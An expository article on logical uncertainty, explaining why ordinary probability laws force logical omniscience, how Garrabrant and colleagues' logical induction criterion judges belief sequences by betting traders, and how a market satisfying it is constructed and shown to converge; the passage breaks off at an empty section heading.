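# Requirements for reasoning under logical uncertainty: convergence, coherent limits and non-dogmatism

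## Uncertainty about mathematics and the processes that reduce it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what a person knows. Someone who knows the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic has enough information to find the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, but doesn't know whether it is a 7 until they calculate it. The study of logical uncertainty draws on logic, probability theory and epistemology. Its main problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and how to revise those probabilities as proofs are found.

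### Two ways of not knowing an output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates uncertainty about mathematics with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because she does not know the input, which depends on a coin toss she did not see. Or she may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd.

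She can find out how the coin fell only by looking, and she can then use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new observations) to update her beliefs. She already has all the information she needs to work out the digit, and only has to calculate it. Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical, and her uncertainty about the digit is logical. Most practical problems involve some of each, since people are unsure both what the facts are and what follows from them. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, announced a paper on the subject and described the logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a program but not its output. No satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed at the time.

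People reason under logical uncertainty tolerably well without a theory. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π, which is far out of reach of any computer. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, although nothing about the digit is random. A mathematician who has not yet tried dividing a very large number N by anything can reasonably put the probability that it is prime at about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. People also have degrees of confidence in conjectures, such as the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. Zhang's theorem does not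 imply the conjecture, but it gave people new evidence even though no fact about the primes had changed.

### Why the laws of probability leave no room for it

The one-tenth assigned to a digit of π cannot be treated as an ordinary probability, and the argument for this is short.

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. Then φ is a theorem, because the calculation of the digit, written out in full, is a proof of it. The sentence "if 1+1=2, then φ" is a theorem too, since a conditional with a provable conclusion is provable whatever its premise. Now take one of the basic laws of probability: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because every possibility in which A holds is also one in which B holds. With "1+1=2" for A and φ for B, the law gives

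P("1+1=2") ≤ P(φ).

Anyone certain that 1+1=2 must therefore be certain of φ. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to "not φ" forces P(φ) to be 0. Assigning φ a probability of one tenth, as any sensible person would, violates the laws of probability in both cases. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Yuan states the laws of probability for sentences as three conditions. A logical truth has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). An assignment that obeys them is coherent. Once the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, every theorem does too, because given those axioms it is equivalent to a logical truth. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms therefore already knows every theorem, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience.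 She cannot learn a digit of π, for example, because she already knows it. She can still learn some things about mathematics, such as that the axioms are consistent, if the axioms do not settle it.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, build this omniscience into their definitions. Their language consists of arithmetic plus some "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate P(v) for "the vth toss yields heads". Every true sentence of pure arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, so only sentences with empirical symbols can be uncertain. This is reasonable for studying how evidence changes opinions about a coin, but it doesn't help someone who wants to bet on a digit they haven't computed.

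The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed the bettor's predicament in a 1967 paper, crediting the statistician L. J. Savage. A person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. An obvious repair is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B, and Hacking's own weaker standard of coherence goes in this direction. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives. The objection seems right, because a person who has proved nothing about the digit could give φ a probability of 0.1 or 0.97, and either would satisfy the relaxed law.

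The object of study must therefore change from a single probability assignment, judged all at once, to a process that produces one assignment after another as proofs come in. Describing such a process requires some vocabulary from logic.

### Sentences, theories and what they leave undecided

A sentence is a closed statement of a formal language, meaning one with no variable left unspecified. For example, "for every x, x+x is even" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because x is unspecified. A theory, usually written Γ, is a set of axioms that a program can list and that is consistent, meaning no contradiction follows from it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

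A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof line by line, so it can also go through all possible texts in order of length, keep those that are proofs, and eventually print each theorem of Γ. But for a theory like PA, no program can determine, for every sentence, whether that sentence will ever be printed.

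Γ refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 form, states that every consistent theory with listable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic leaves at least one sentence neither proved nor refuted. Such a sentence is independent of the theory. The usual example for PA is Con(PA), the sentence "no proof from the axioms of PA ends in 0=1". Assuming, as nearly all mathematicians do, that the theorems of PA are true of the ordinary whole numbers, PA neither proves Con(PA), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nor refutes it.

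A long enough calculation settles any digit of π, so a claim about a digit is never independent of PA, and a reasoner assigning it a probability will eventually see it proved or refuted. She can wait forever for PA to settle Con(PA), so the probability she ends up with will have to rest on something other than a proof in PA.

A completion of Γ assigns true or false to every sentence, consistently and in agreement with Γ. Con(PA) is true in some completions of PA and false in others. A completion of the second kind makes it true that some number encodes a proof of 0=1, but false that 0 does, that 1 does, and so on for every particular number. No contradiction follows, because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of these truth values. Adding Con(PA) to the axioms does not settle every sentence. The enlarged theory is also consistent and listable, so Gödel's theorem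 applies to it too, and the same is true however many times the step is repeated. Coherent assignments are weighted mixtures of completions.

Logicians classify sentences by how their "for every" and "there is" are nested, and two classes matter for the requirements. A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") has the form "for every x, a checkable fact holds", where a program can decide the fact for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify, so PA refutes every false Π1 sentence. A Π1 sentence independent of PA must therefore be true. Con(PA) is one such sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues give a more concrete example, a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a given input proves the claim for that input,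 but no number of runs proves it for all inputs.

A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable fact about x and y holds". An example is "program p stops on every input", which says that for every input x there is a number of steps y within which p stops. Even a single counterexample may be impossible to check. If p runs forever on input 12, someone watching it run only ever learns that it has not stopped yet.

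### Beliefs that change from day to day

A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite list of theorems of Γ and can add to it each day. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, the list on day n contains all the theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, though some appear very late.

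The reasoner has a belief sequence (P_1, P_2, ...), a computable series of probability assignments to sentences, one for each day. It is like a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. Writing the numbers down separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more effort. For example, everyone knows that 1+1 is even, but most people could tell whether a sum of several dozen ones is even only by counting them, and until they have counted, the answer is not among their beliefs.

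The limit P_∞(φ) is the value on which the probabilities P_1(φ), P_2(φ), ... settle, where they do settle. An invented belief sequence over PA might run like this:

| Sentence | Day 1 | Day 1,000 | Day 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 or 1, as the calculation decides | the same |
| Con(PA) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

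The probability of one-tenth that coherence rules out can now appear in the middle of the table, because only the last column has to satisfy the laws of probability.

It is easy to build a belief sequence that eventually gets the first two rows right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that starts every sentence at probability 0, searches through all proofs, and raises a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof of it. A program can do this, every probability settles, and exactly the theorems end at 1. But Con(PA) and its negation both stay at 0, although one of them must be true and their probabilities should add up to 1. Getting the theorems right is therefore not enough, because the probabilities can still be incoherent for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved.

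A quantity is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses converge to it, even if there is no computable bound on when the guesses become close. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever stops by answering "no" each day until that program stops, and "yes" from then on. The guess changes at most once and is eventually correct for every program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this question for all programs, so there is no general way to compute a day after which a "no" is certain to be right. The limit of a belief sequence is also limit-computable. Whoever runs the process can compute P_n for any n, but in general cannot tell how far P_n(φ) still is from P_∞(φ).

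### Where the requirements come from

According to Gaifman and Snir, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. His language had names and a few one-place predicates, but no quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"). Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) moved to a full language with quantifiers and to arbitrary probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with both the formal notion of coherence and the requirement that enough instances of a universal law should bring certainty about it. In 1967, Savage and Hacking argued for considering reasoners who lack the resources to compute everything. Gaifman and Snir called giving probability 0 to a consistent sentence "dogmatism", because no evidence can alter that commitment.

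*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) adopts that term and lists six desired properties. Two of these are that the probabilities should reduce to ordinary deduction when they are all 0 or 1, and that evidence should be able to confirm universal hypotheses. In the same year, Abram Demski formally stated a stronger requirement, that whole infinite theories, and not only single sentences, should keep a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues believe he was the first to do so. Their 2016 paper collects seventeen requirements from this literature.

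Lists of requirements are useful because, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, it is not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. There is no agreed probability for Con(PA), for example, so nobody can test a method by comparing its output with the right answer. But people do have firm opinions about particular failures. A reasoner who is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9 is doing something wrong. Each requirement turns an opinion of this sort into a property that a proposed method can be proved to have or lack.

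Comparing the requirements shows how they are related. Sometimes meeting a few is enough to meet many others. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to meet only two of the seventeen, computability and a betting criterion, and derived ten others from these. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shortened version, lists only those twelve. Sometimes requirements are hard to meet together. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that its researchers had found a way to get each of two desirable properties, then had difficulty getting both at once. Some combinations are impossible, and knowing this early can save researchers years of work.

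These requirements are based on intuitions, so they are only as reliable as those intuitions. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt one of their own requirements, that a reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it, because it is hard to say where the regress should stop. Each requirement therefore needs its own argument, and a designer who finds that two of them conflict has to judge which argument is weaker.

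Seven of the seventeen bear directly on where a belief sequence ends up and how it behaves on the way. Convergence has no separate entry among the seventeen, because talk of the beliefs that a reasoner is approaching takes it for granted, but a process can fail at it and it needs its own test. With it the requirements are these:

- Computability: a program produces each day's probabilities.
- Convergence: the probabilities of each sentence settle on a limit.
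- Coherence in the limit: the limits obey the laws of probability with respect to everything Γ proves.
- Non-dogmatism: the limit is below 1 for every sentence Γ does not prove and above 0 for every sentence Γ does not refute.
- Uniform non-dogmatism: every listable set of axioms consistent with Γ keeps a positive probability as a whole.
- The Gaifman condition: the probability of "for every x" equals the limit of the probabilities of ever longer finite conjunctions of its instances.
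- Approximate coherence: the probabilities roughly respect known logical relations between sentences on ordinary days, before the limit.
- Inexploitability: no betting strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time makes unbounded gains against the reasoner at bounded risk.

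## A betting test for changing beliefs

A belief sequence is hard to judge one probability at a time, because new proofs can make a sensible probability unreasonable. We can instead judge the whole sequence by treating each day's probabilities as prices at which the reasoner has to buy and sell bets, and checking whether anyone could keep taking money from her forever. This test adapts an older argument for the ordinary laws of probability, which has to be modified before it can apply to someone who is uncertain about mathematics.

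### The classical argument and its defect

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee one side a loss. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

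The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this reasoning to Frank Ramsey and gives a similar set of bets for violations of each law of probability. For example, if someone prices a logical truth below $1, the bookmaker buys a ticket on it from her and collects the full dollar. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose prices obey the laws.

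The recipe for logical truths assumes too much about what people can know. Let φ again be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". The reasoner prices it at 10 cents, and the bookmaker has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects $1. If it isn't, he sells her one for 10 cents and pays nothing. He is certain to win because he knows one theorem that she doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this criticism to Ellery Eells (1990) and conclude that only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from such a bookmaker. *Embedded Agency* (2019) pictures the consequences of a belief as a tree, where anyone who has explored branches that the reasoner hasn't can make a Dutch book against her.

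The classical test can even favour a reckless guess over an honest estimate. A reasoner with no idea about the digit is sure to lose if she quotes her honest price of 10 cents, but nobody can beat her if she guesses a price of $1 or zero and happens to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar cases to argue that reasonable degrees of belief can differ from safe betting odds.

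*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops a repair that goes back to Hacking. A loss counts as sure only if it occurs in every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, and these may include logically impossible ones. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". Before the reasoner notices the connection, she has not ruled out any of the eight combinations of true and false, and no prices between zero and $1 expose her to a sure loss. Once she notices it, four combinations remain. To avoid a sure loss, she must then price C at least as high as A and at least as high as B, but no higher than the sum of their prices. If she later learns that A and B exclude each other, three combinations remain and the price of C must equal that sum.

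This removes the unfair bookmaker, but a reasoner could still pass the test while pricing "this digit is a 7" at 97 cents for every digit of π she has not yet computed, as long as she corrects each price once she computes the digit. Her mistake shows only over a long run of bets. Someone who kept selling her these tickets would steadily make money, provided that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s, as everyone expects.

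### Shares, traders and net worth

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore judge the reasoner over an infinite sequence of days. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner must buy and sell shares in φ at the price P_n(φ), in whatever quantity anyone wants. They call the sequence of daily price lists a market, and it is the same thing as the belief sequence.

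A trader is a strategy that places orders every day. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. Buying costs cash at the current price and selling brings cash in. A trader may also sell shares that it does not own, which commits it to paying out $1 a share if the sentence is true. One of their examples is a trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about a famous conjecture:

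| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 |

The purchase costs $3.60 and the sales bring in $1.13, so the trader has spent a net $2.47. The value of its holdings depends on which of the sentences are true, which may still be unknown on the day of the trade.

The solution is to value the holdings separately in every world that is still open. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is open on day n if it respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives and makes true everything the deductive process has published by then. It need not respect arithmetic, so until the process publishes "1+1=2" there are open worlds in which that sentence is false. The standard is this low because a program can check a finite set of holdings by running through the possible truth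 values of the sentences involved, but no program can recognise every conflict with PA. As the process publishes more sentences, it rules out more worlds, and the only ones that stay open on every day are the completions of Γ.

In the example, before anyone has published "1+1=2", the trader's net worth ranges from −$6.47, if that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true, to +$1.53. After the sentence is published, the net worth can only be +$0.53 if the conjecture is true or +$1.53 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues call such values plausible assessments of the trader's net worth.

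They can now define exploitation. Write T_1, T_2, ... for the trader's daily trades, cash included, and W(T_1 + ... + T_n) for the value of everything it holds after day n in the world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T_1 + ... + T_n) : n is any day and W is any world open on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is some sum that the trader never risks losing more than, but there is no limit to what it may gain.

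The bookmaker who has calculated one digit of π no longer makes the reasoner fail the test. He gains 90 cents on each share he buys at 10 cents, and he can keep buying until she learns the digit. She then raises her price to $1, and his winnings stop growing. The test allows temporary ignorance and penalises only mistakes from which someone could profit without limit.

### Two ways to make money without limit

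Consider a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader who buys one share every day. Suppose the process publishes the sentence on day 100. The trader's plausible net worth then develops like this:

| Day | Cash spent | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | +$500 | +$500 |

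On day 100 every world in which the shares are worthless drops out, and from then on the trader gains 50 cents a day. It never risked more than $49.50, so it exploits the market. If the sentence were published later, the trader would risk more but would still exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a person behind the market who must pay out on every share as soon as the process publishes the sentence. That person would then lose 50 cents a day indefinitely.

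The same strategy fails against a steady price of 50 cents for Con(PA). PA never proves or disproves that sentence, so worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false always remain possible. After n days the trader is up 50n cents in some of these worlds and down 50n cents in the others. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market, and the reasoner can keep her price.

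A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither purchase will ever pay out. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat the deal every day, and so it exploits the market.

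This example shows why the definition values a trader's holdings in worlds rather than counting payments. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a market that paid only on proof would be a market in provability. Shares in Con(PA) and in its negation would both be worthless, since PA proves neither, and their fair prices would add up to 0. When holdings are valued in worlds, the two shares are together worth exactly $1. The proof-searching reasoner of the previous section therefore fails the test, because it keeps both prices at 0 forever, and a trader can take one share of each for free every day and be $1 richer each time.

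The gains only have to grow without limit in some open worlds, as long as the losses stay limited in all of them. This makes the test stricter than a ban on sure losses, and the requirement that the probabilities of independent sentences stay away from 0 and 1 depends on that extra strictness.

### The logical induction criterion

Under Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n^10. Their main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable belief sequence that meets the criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as one answer to the problem of assigning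 probabilities to unproved statements.

The limit on computing time builds on a 1979 observation by Kennedy and Chihara, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They noted that a bettor with incoherent odds may avoid losses if making a book against those odds would require knowing a very complicated logical truth. The criterion makes this idea precise by fixing how much computing the bookmaker may do. A sentence about the market itself shows why some limit is unavoidable.

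Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". Gödel's self-reference techniques let us write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic, with a new version for each day. If the price is 40 cents, χ is true, and a share bought at 40 cents is worth $1. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false, and someone who sold a share at 60 cents owes nothing. A trader with enough time to compute the day's price in advance would know whether to buy or sell, and would gain at least 50 cents per share. It could wait until the process had settled that day's version, then trade on a new one, and repeat this forever at small risk. Every computable market would therefore lose to some computable trader. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to do computations that the traders don't have time to do, so no logical inductor can produce all its prices in polynomial time.

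Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, because polynomial-time procedures are easy to combine into new ones that also run in polynomial time. They say in their shorter paper that the choice is not crucial to the definition. Allowing only linear-time traders would make the test easier, so less capable but faster reasoners could pass it.

Even a very fast trader could cause trouble with χ if it were allowed to react abruptly to the price. One such trader buys a share when the price is below 50 cents and sells a share when it is 50 cents or more. It trades at every price and always wins, without any advance computing. The definition therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and move smoothly from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at exactly 50 cents.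 Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, since a continuous trader cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in price.

They illustrate the effect with a friend who can read your beliefs with a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will assign this same claim a probability below 80%. If you grow confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt the claim, and if you grow confident that you won't, you have a reason to believe it. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences behave the same way.

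Formally, a trader calculates the size of each order from past and present prices and fixed rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and a form of division that never divides by anything near 0. These operations are enough for useful strategies. For example, a trader can compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ" and, if they differ by δ, buy δ shares of the cheaper and sell δ shares of the more expensive. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5. The two holdings cancel in every world, so the trader keeps a cent without having to judge whether φ is true.

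### Building a market that no fast trader can exploit

The construction works by first finding prices that defeat a single trader and then packing all the traders into one.

Suppose the reasoner knows a trader's strategy for today, meaning the orders it would place at each possible list of prices. If only one sentence is being traded, she can set a price at which the trader can't profit. If the trader would buy at low prices and sell at high ones, there is a price in between at which it does neither, because its orders change continuously with the price. If it would buy at every price, she sets the price at $1, and a share bought for $1 can't make a profit. If it would sell at every price, she sets the price at $0. *Defensive forecasting* contains an earlier theorem of this kind. If an opponent announces a continuous betting strategy before each round, a forecaster can choose probabilities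 that never let the opponent's capital grow.

When there are many sentences, the trader's orders for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the reasoner must find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at zero and $1. The rule is continuous and maps each list of prices to a list of prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map of a solid cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it can't gain in any world.

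The exact prices may be irrational, so the program searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 1/2^n dollars in every world. These gains total at most $1 over all days. This step uses no theorems. Any mathematical information reflected in the market's prices comes from the traders and from the rule that limits their losses.

If one trader in a group gains without limit while another loses without limit, the losses can offset the gains. The program therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Each day it checks every open world and, if necessary, scales down the trader's orders so that its total losses can't exceed b in any of them. Suppose the budget is $5, the trader is already down $3 in some open world, and today's orders could lose another $4 there. The trader has only $2 left to lose, so the program halves the orders.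 Once a trader has lost its whole budget in a world that is open at the time, it stops trading permanently. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget it trades exactly as before.

In the example of "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a buyer with a small budget soon has to stop adding to its holdings, because the published theorems don't yet rule out worlds in which its shares are worthless. Buyers that start late enough or have a large enough budget are still trading when the process publishes the sentence. From then on they can only gain, so their budgets no longer limit their purchases. They keep ordering shares at any price below $1, and the reasoner can stop them from gaining only by raising the price.

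The next step is to combine the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the standard method is to list all pairs of a program and a polynomial and run each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader does nothing that day. This list contains every efficient trader and nothing else. On day n, the combining program takes the first n traders, gives each one every budget b = 1, 2, 3, ..., and adds up all their orders, with weight 1/2^(k+b) for the kth trader on budget b. The sum over budgets is infinite, but a program can calculate it because each trader's orders stop changing once the budget is large enough.

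The kth trader on budget b can lose at most b dollars. After weighting, this adds at most b/2^(k+b) dollars to the combined trader's losses, so those losses total at most $2 across all traders and budgets. If any single trader exploits the market, its gains on some budget have no limit. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of those gains and can lose at most $2 on the rest, so it exploits the market too.

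Each day, the complete algorithm computes the combined trader's strategy from the prices so far, then searches for prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. The combined trader never makes as much as $1 in total, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

Very little of this is specific to logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) applies the same approach to predicting sequences of observations. It proves that, for any countable collection of gamblers, some forecaster prevents every one of them from making an infinite profit on a finite budget.

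### Running time and speed of convergence

This algorithm is too slow to use in practice. For each candidate list of prices, it has to check the combined trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. With only 50 sentences there can be about 10^15 assignments, and the program may have to try a great many lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time abysmal, but give no formula for it because it depends heavily on how the program orders traders and rational numbers. They compare the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a series of observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but it inspired practical methods that combine many predictors.

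*Logical Induction* suggests that there is a trade-off between how long the reasoner computes each day and how many days her prices take to settle, but it leaves the exact form open. If the theory can describe computations, then for every logical inductor, however efficient, no program can calculate in advance when the price of a theorem will be close to $1.

Suppose there were such a program. For every sentence φ and margin ε, it would output a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Anyone could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the program's output for that margin, on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ isn't a theorem, the second search succeeds, because a logical inductor's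 price for any unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem, so no such program can exist.

The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Replacing the first million price lists with nonsense gives traders only a limited amount of extra profit, and the result is still a logical inductor. Someone who knows nothing about how a process works cannot establish whether it meets the criterion by watching it for any finite time.

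### What a betting argument can justify

Nobody trades with a logical inductor, so one can ask what talk of money adds. The same question arises for the classical argument, since a person with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, and may refuse to bet if she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Alan Hájek's point that if a set of bets guarantees a loss, anyone taking the other side is guaranteed a gain, so incoherence might even be profitable.

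Another suspicion about logical induction is that its justification came after the theory. If researchers arrive at a method in some other way and then notice that a certain class of bettors can't exploit it, this may do little to explain why the method is good. An ingenious person can find a formal justification for many theories, so finding one doesn't show that thinking about bets leads to good theories.

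This is a reasonable doubt about how to do research, but it matters less for judging the criterion. The definition of exploitation doesn't mention settling, the laws of probability or independent sentences, yet it implies ten requirements that other people had proposed for their own reasons, some decades earlier. A justification made to fit one algorithm would be unlikely to do that. The proofs that a logical inductor meets these requirements also share a method, which is to assume that it fails one and describe a fast trader who would profit from the failure. For instance, if a price kept swinging up and down for ever, a trader could buy low and sell high. The trader is a precise description of a mistake that a fast program could detect, and the mistake is there whether or not anyone bets on it.

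The reply is good enough to make the criterion useful as a common source for many requirements, but not to make it a complete account of good reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures part of one. They accept that people may disagree about how well the criterion meets requirements that it satisfies only in the limit, or with errors that shrink very slowly. Their algorithm is inefficient, and it can't direct computation to the question that somebody needs answered.

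The first of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's two complaints about the foundations is that the market takes a theory such as PA as given, so it gives no reason to trust that theory. They would like to say that we should trust formal theories because they make a lot of money on the market. This seems right, since the published theorems determine which worlds remain possible and no trader can bet against them for long.

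Their second complaint, that the market takes no account of the meaning of "for every" and "there is", needs qualifying. The deductive process publishes the theorems of logic as well as those of arithmetic, including every sentence of the form "if 3 has the property, then some number has it". Traders can therefore force the price of "some number has it" to be, in the limit, at least as high as the price of any single instance. They cannot force it down to the limit of the prices of "0 has it, or 1 has it, or ... or n has it" as n grows, because there may be completions of Γ in which "some number has it" is true but all of these finite statements are false. To deal with this, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different kind of share, which its owner can exchange for a share in any finite "or" of instances she chooses.

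## Checking that the probabilities settle

A belief sequence settles on a sentence φ if there is a number v, called the limit P_∞(φ), such that for every margin ε > 0, P_n(φ) stays within ε of v from some day on. The sequence converges if it settles on every sentence. Sentences may settle at different rates, and there need not be any day on which all of them are close to their limits. There is no such day for the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, because by any given day the algorithm has computed probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and every other sentence counts as having probability 0. Infinitely many theorems are therefore still at 0, although their limit is 1.

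A designer should check convergence first, because coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism are both requirements on limits. If the probability of Con(PA) keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, it has no limit to test against either requirement. The reasoner also loses money on every swing to a trader who buys bets on Con(PA) when the probability is low and sells them when it is high.

The probability of φ fails to settle exactly when there are two numbers a < b such that it is below a on infinitely many days and above b on infinitely many days. Small daily changes don't show that it has settled. Suppose the probability on day n is 0.5 + 0.3 sin(ln n). By day 1,000,000 it changes by less than 0.0000003 a day, so an observer could easily believe that it had settled. But it keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.8, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 that begins on day N ends around day 23N. A probability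 that jumps from one side of 0.5 to the other every day does settle if the jumps shrink to zero. No finite number of observations can show whether a probability settles, so this has to be proved.

### A trader that profits from every swing

Suppose the price of Con(PA) in some market falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader waits for a price below 40 cents and buys one share. It then waits for a price above 60 cents, sells the share and starts again. Its first three swings might go like this:

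| Day | Price | Order | Net worth if Con(PA) is false | Net worth if Con(PA) is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 cents | buy 1 | −$0.35 | +$0.65 |
| 40 | 64 cents | sell 1 | +$0.29 | +$0.29 |
| 500 | 38 cents | buy 1 | −$0.09 | +$0.91 |
| 7,000 | 62 cents | sell 1 | +$0.53 | +$0.53 |
| 90,000 | 31 cents | buy 1 | +$0.22 | +$1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 66 cents | sell 1 | +$0.88 | +$0.88 |

The trader gains at least 20 cents on each swing. It never owns more than one share, bought for less than 40 cents, so its net worth never falls below −$0.40. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market, and no logical inductor can have prices like these. The strategy works even though PA never proves or refutes Con(PA), because the trader has sold everything by the end of each swing. The steady buyer of Con(PA) in the previous section failed because it kept accumulating shares.

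The same argument works for any sentence and any gap between a and b. Each sentence and pair of rational thresholds has its own trader, with the sentence and thresholds written into its program, so the trader doesn't have to discover which sentence's probability is swinging or how widely. A logical inductor must not be exploitable by any of these traders.

### Continuous orders and limited risk

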